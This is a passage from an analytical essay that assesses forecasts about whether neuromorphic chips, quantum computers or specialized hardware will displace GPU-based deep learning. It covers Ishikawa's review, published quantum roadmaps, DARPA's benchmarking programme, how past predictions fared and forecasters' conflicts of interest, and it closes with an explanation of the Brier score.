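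Ishikawa is too optimistic about quantum computing in suggesting that Grover's search algorithm could help reinforcement learning programs explore their options. According to the break-even formula from Gundlach's group, the algorithm would give an advantage at today's speeds only to a program with more than about 10²⁶ possible actions.

Some arguments against spiking networks are stronger than others. Ishikawa's review relies on energy studies by Yan's and Shen's groups, which are solid, but their results are sensitive to how much energy it takes to send a spike. Ishikawa also argues that spikes carry too little information for language. Later results from SpikingBrain2.0 weaken that claim, although its developers converted the model from an ordinary one.

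Ishikawa then criticizes the goal of copying the brain, arguing that a faithful copy would inherit the small working memory and slow learning that evolution left people with. For example, researchers trained an image network on ImageNet in 74.7 seconds, while a person would need months or years to learn as much. But that network learned from more than a million labeled photographs on a large cluster of GPUs, and a child needs far fewer labeled examples and far less power. The criticism also doesn't apply to most current neuromorphic hardware. NorthPole and Loihi 2 borrow a few ideas from the brain but don't try to reproduce its psychology.

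For the third step, Ishikawa cites gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. With tools, it scored 97.9% on the 2025 AIME competition. OpenAI reported this score itself, but later results in mathematics support the general point. Ishikawa describes reasoning models as starting a self-improving and sustainable cycle. This description omits a point Ord emphasizes, that each further gain from reinforcement learning and longer answers takes more compute than the last.

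The evidence on specialized chips is the weakest, because much of it comes from the companies that sell them:

- Groq reported that its chips generate text ten times as fast as GPUs, with ten times the energy efficiency, on a model with 70 billion parameters.
- Etched projected, before releasing its Sohu chip, that an eight-chip server would match 160 H100s.

Ishikawa writes that independent research confirmed Groq's advantage. That research found up to 20 times less delay than on an Nvidia A100, but it used models like GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters. The results provide little evidence about energy use on a model nearly 50 times larger.

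Ishikawa also compares AI with Bitcoin mining, where specialized chips improved efficiency thousands of times. But mining repeats the same calculation, while developers keep changing the design of neural networks. Specialized chips have brought much smaller gains in AI so far. In Epoch AI's comparison, Google's TPU v6e offered only about 2.6 times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300.

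The conclusion still holds despite these weaknesses, since it depends mostly on the training problem and on the calculations in the earlier sections. But it is hard to test, because Ishikawa writes "near term", "anytime soon" and "foreseeable future" without giving a year or a probability.

### Reasons to expect a successor

Some researchers think deep learning's dominance is temporary. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a white paper from a US group that promotes computing research, bases this view on history. Symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each seemed to begin a new age of AI and led to important applications before newer approaches replaced them. People find it hard to imagine what could follow a paradigm while it is dominant, so deep learning's current success is weak evidence that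 it will last.

The Computing Community Consortium wrote its paper after holding roundtable discussions with AAAI fellows. In the paper, the Consortium points to weaknesses in reasoning and causal understanding, and recommends that researchers put more effort into alternatives instead of only refining what already works.

The historical pattern is real, but three cases are too few to predict when the next change will come. The reasons earlier approaches lost support also matter. In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists, but the boom collapsed. Recent measurements of deep learning show no comparable failure of the method, although investors could still lose patience with its costs. The white paper also notes that each new approach built on the insights of earlier ones. A successor to deep learning could therefore still contain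 large neural networks, and this history doesn't make a neuromorphic or quantum successor more likely than a new algorithm running on GPUs.

Supporters of neuromorphic hardware argue more specifically that much more efficient computing must be physically possible, because the brain runs on about 20 watts, and that electricity could become a tight limit on data centers. Their own publications also identify gaps: training still depends on conventional hardware (Katti and colleagues), and the field lacks agreed tests (the NeuroBench group). To replace GPUs in AI development, neuromorphic chips would also need software that ordinary developers could use and enough memory for large models. Intel's Lip-Bu Tan wants to spend 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, which would take until at least 2036.

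Supporters of quantum computing also expect it to contribute sooner than Ishikawa's conclusion might suggest, but in a different way. Tomašev and colleagues propose training neural networks on the results of quantum calculations, which could become valuable within a decade without displacing deep learning.

### Quantum roadmaps

Quantum companies publish plans with targets that outsiders can check. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists 50 milestones from 21 companies: 27 delivered, 21 announced and 2 slipped. Of the 29 with a known outcome, 93% count as delivered. These are some of them:

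| Milestone | Announced | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom Computing: 1,180 qubits | October 2023 | 2023 | Delivered |
| Google: error correction that improves as the code gets bigger | December 2024 | 2024 | Delivered |
| Google: high-quality "magic states" | October 2026 | 2026 | Delivered |
| Google: logical qubit with one error per million | February 2023 | No date | Not delivered |
| Google: a million physical qubits | February 2023 | No date | Not delivered |
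| Tuoyuan: 100 logical qubits | October 2026 | No date | Not delivered |

The 93% figure is a misleading measure of how well companies predict their own progress. In the first three rows, the company announced the milestone after achieving it, so these weren't forecasts. The three undelivered targets have no deadlines, so they can't be late. The full list also includes an encryption product from Cloudflare, which doesn't build quantum computers.

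In 2020, IBM promised a processor with 1,121 qubits by 2023, and it delivered the chip, called Condor, on time. But the number of qubits turned out to be a poor measure of what a machine can do. IBM's 2026 sampling experiment used only 76 physical qubits, because their reliability mattered more than their number.

Google's magic states matter more for useful calculations. A magic state is a specially prepared qubit that an error-corrected computer consumes to perform a T gate, which was far less reliable than other gates in Quantinuum's experiments. Quantum Brief gives a fidelity of 0.9999, or about 100 errors per million, roughly 40 times fewer than without the new method. The computer keeps about 8% of its attempts. Discarding the rest does less harm than in IBM's experiment, because a computer can prepare magic states separately and doesn't have to restart the whole calculation when an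 attempt fails.

Deep learning would remain out of reach for quantum computers even if companies met their published roadmaps in full. At 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, the million physical qubits on Google's roadmap would provide 250 logical qubits. In June 2025, IBM announced plans for Starling, a 2029 machine with 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million gates. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that Grover's algorithm would need only 87 logical qubits to reach its break-even size, but about 10¹³ rounds. Starling would have enough qubits, but it would need to run at least 100,000 times as many operations.

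The US defense research agency DARPA checks such plans through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. Reviewers assess whether any company can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs to run. Companies first describe a design and then give a detailed plan for building it. In Stage C, the reviewers test whether the hardware can work as promised. Atom Computing announced in October 2026 that it had reached Stage C, and Quantum Brief marks this as a company claim.

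DARPA's reviewers can examine confidential designs and don't sell quantum computers, so their judgement is more credible than a company's press release. But a company can enter Stage C without having built a useful machine. A machine could also meet DARPA's goal by simulating chemicals, even if it couldn't help train a language model.

Expert surveys on quantum computing have the same problem. In the best known, Canada's Global Risk Institute asks specialists when a quantum computer could break a common form of encryption within a day. Codebreaking benefits from an exponential quantum speed-up that most of deep learning lacks, so even an early date would be little evidence that quantum computers will soon be useful for AI.

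### How older forecasts turned out

In 2017, IBM predicted that AI hardware would move from conventional accelerators to analogue devices and then to quantum computers. The order has held so far, mostly because the first stage hasn't ended. Nine years later, GPUs and other digital chips still do nearly all AI computing. IBM itself ran its 8-billion-parameter language model on NorthPole, a digital design, rather than on its analogue chips. IBM judged sensibly which technology was closest to use, but it did not anticipate how much digital chips could still improve.

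Deep learning is used far more widely in AI than neuromorphic or quantum computing. The largest neuromorphic demonstrations now run converted deep learning models, and quantum researchers use neural networks to decode errors, so it was misleading to describe the three as competitors in a race, as commentators also did in the late 2010s. *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2017 headline, that neuromorphic chips were destined for "deep learning—or obscurity", was closer to what happened.

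Forecasts about AI have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Investors in expert systems expected too much of AI in the 1980s, while in 2020 Thompson's group overestimated the cost of better image recognition a hundredfold. Most of these forecasters knew their subject well, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

### Interests and track records

Many forecasters have money or reputations at stake. Quantum companies need investors to believe in their roadmaps, and AI developers need investors to believe in continued scaling. Panel experts can have interests too. Two of the three outside contributors to AAAI's hardware chapter, Bill Dally of Nvidia and Norm Jouppi of Google, work for companies that design the leading conventional AI chips. They are also among the people who know most about the subject, so excluding them would have made the chapter worse.

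A forecast deserves more weight when it goes against the forecaster's interest. Tan would gain from promising investors a new architecture soon, but still gave a timeline of 10 to 15 years. Similarly, Zhao's lead author said that the group's quantum results did not yet imply that they would be immediately useful for large language models.

A track record is better evidence, but only if it includes the failures. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) describes making predictions each year and later grading them, which few forecasters do. The report's examples include correct predictions that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm and that an open model would overtake OpenAI's o1, but a reader would need the full list of hits and misses to judge the method. Benaich has also invested in AI companies since 2013.

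Forecasters can make their record measurable by attaching a probability and a deadline to each prediction. A common measure, the Brier score, is:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a company will train a leading language model mainly on neuromorphic chips by the end of 2030. The score will be 0.01 if nobody does and 0.81 if somebody does. A single score is weak evidence of skill, but an average over many predictions separates good judgement from luck. Ishikawa's conclusion and AI100's expectation of smaller models can't be scored, because neither has a probability or a deadline. IBM's plan for Starling at least has a deadline, so anyone will be able to check it in 2029.
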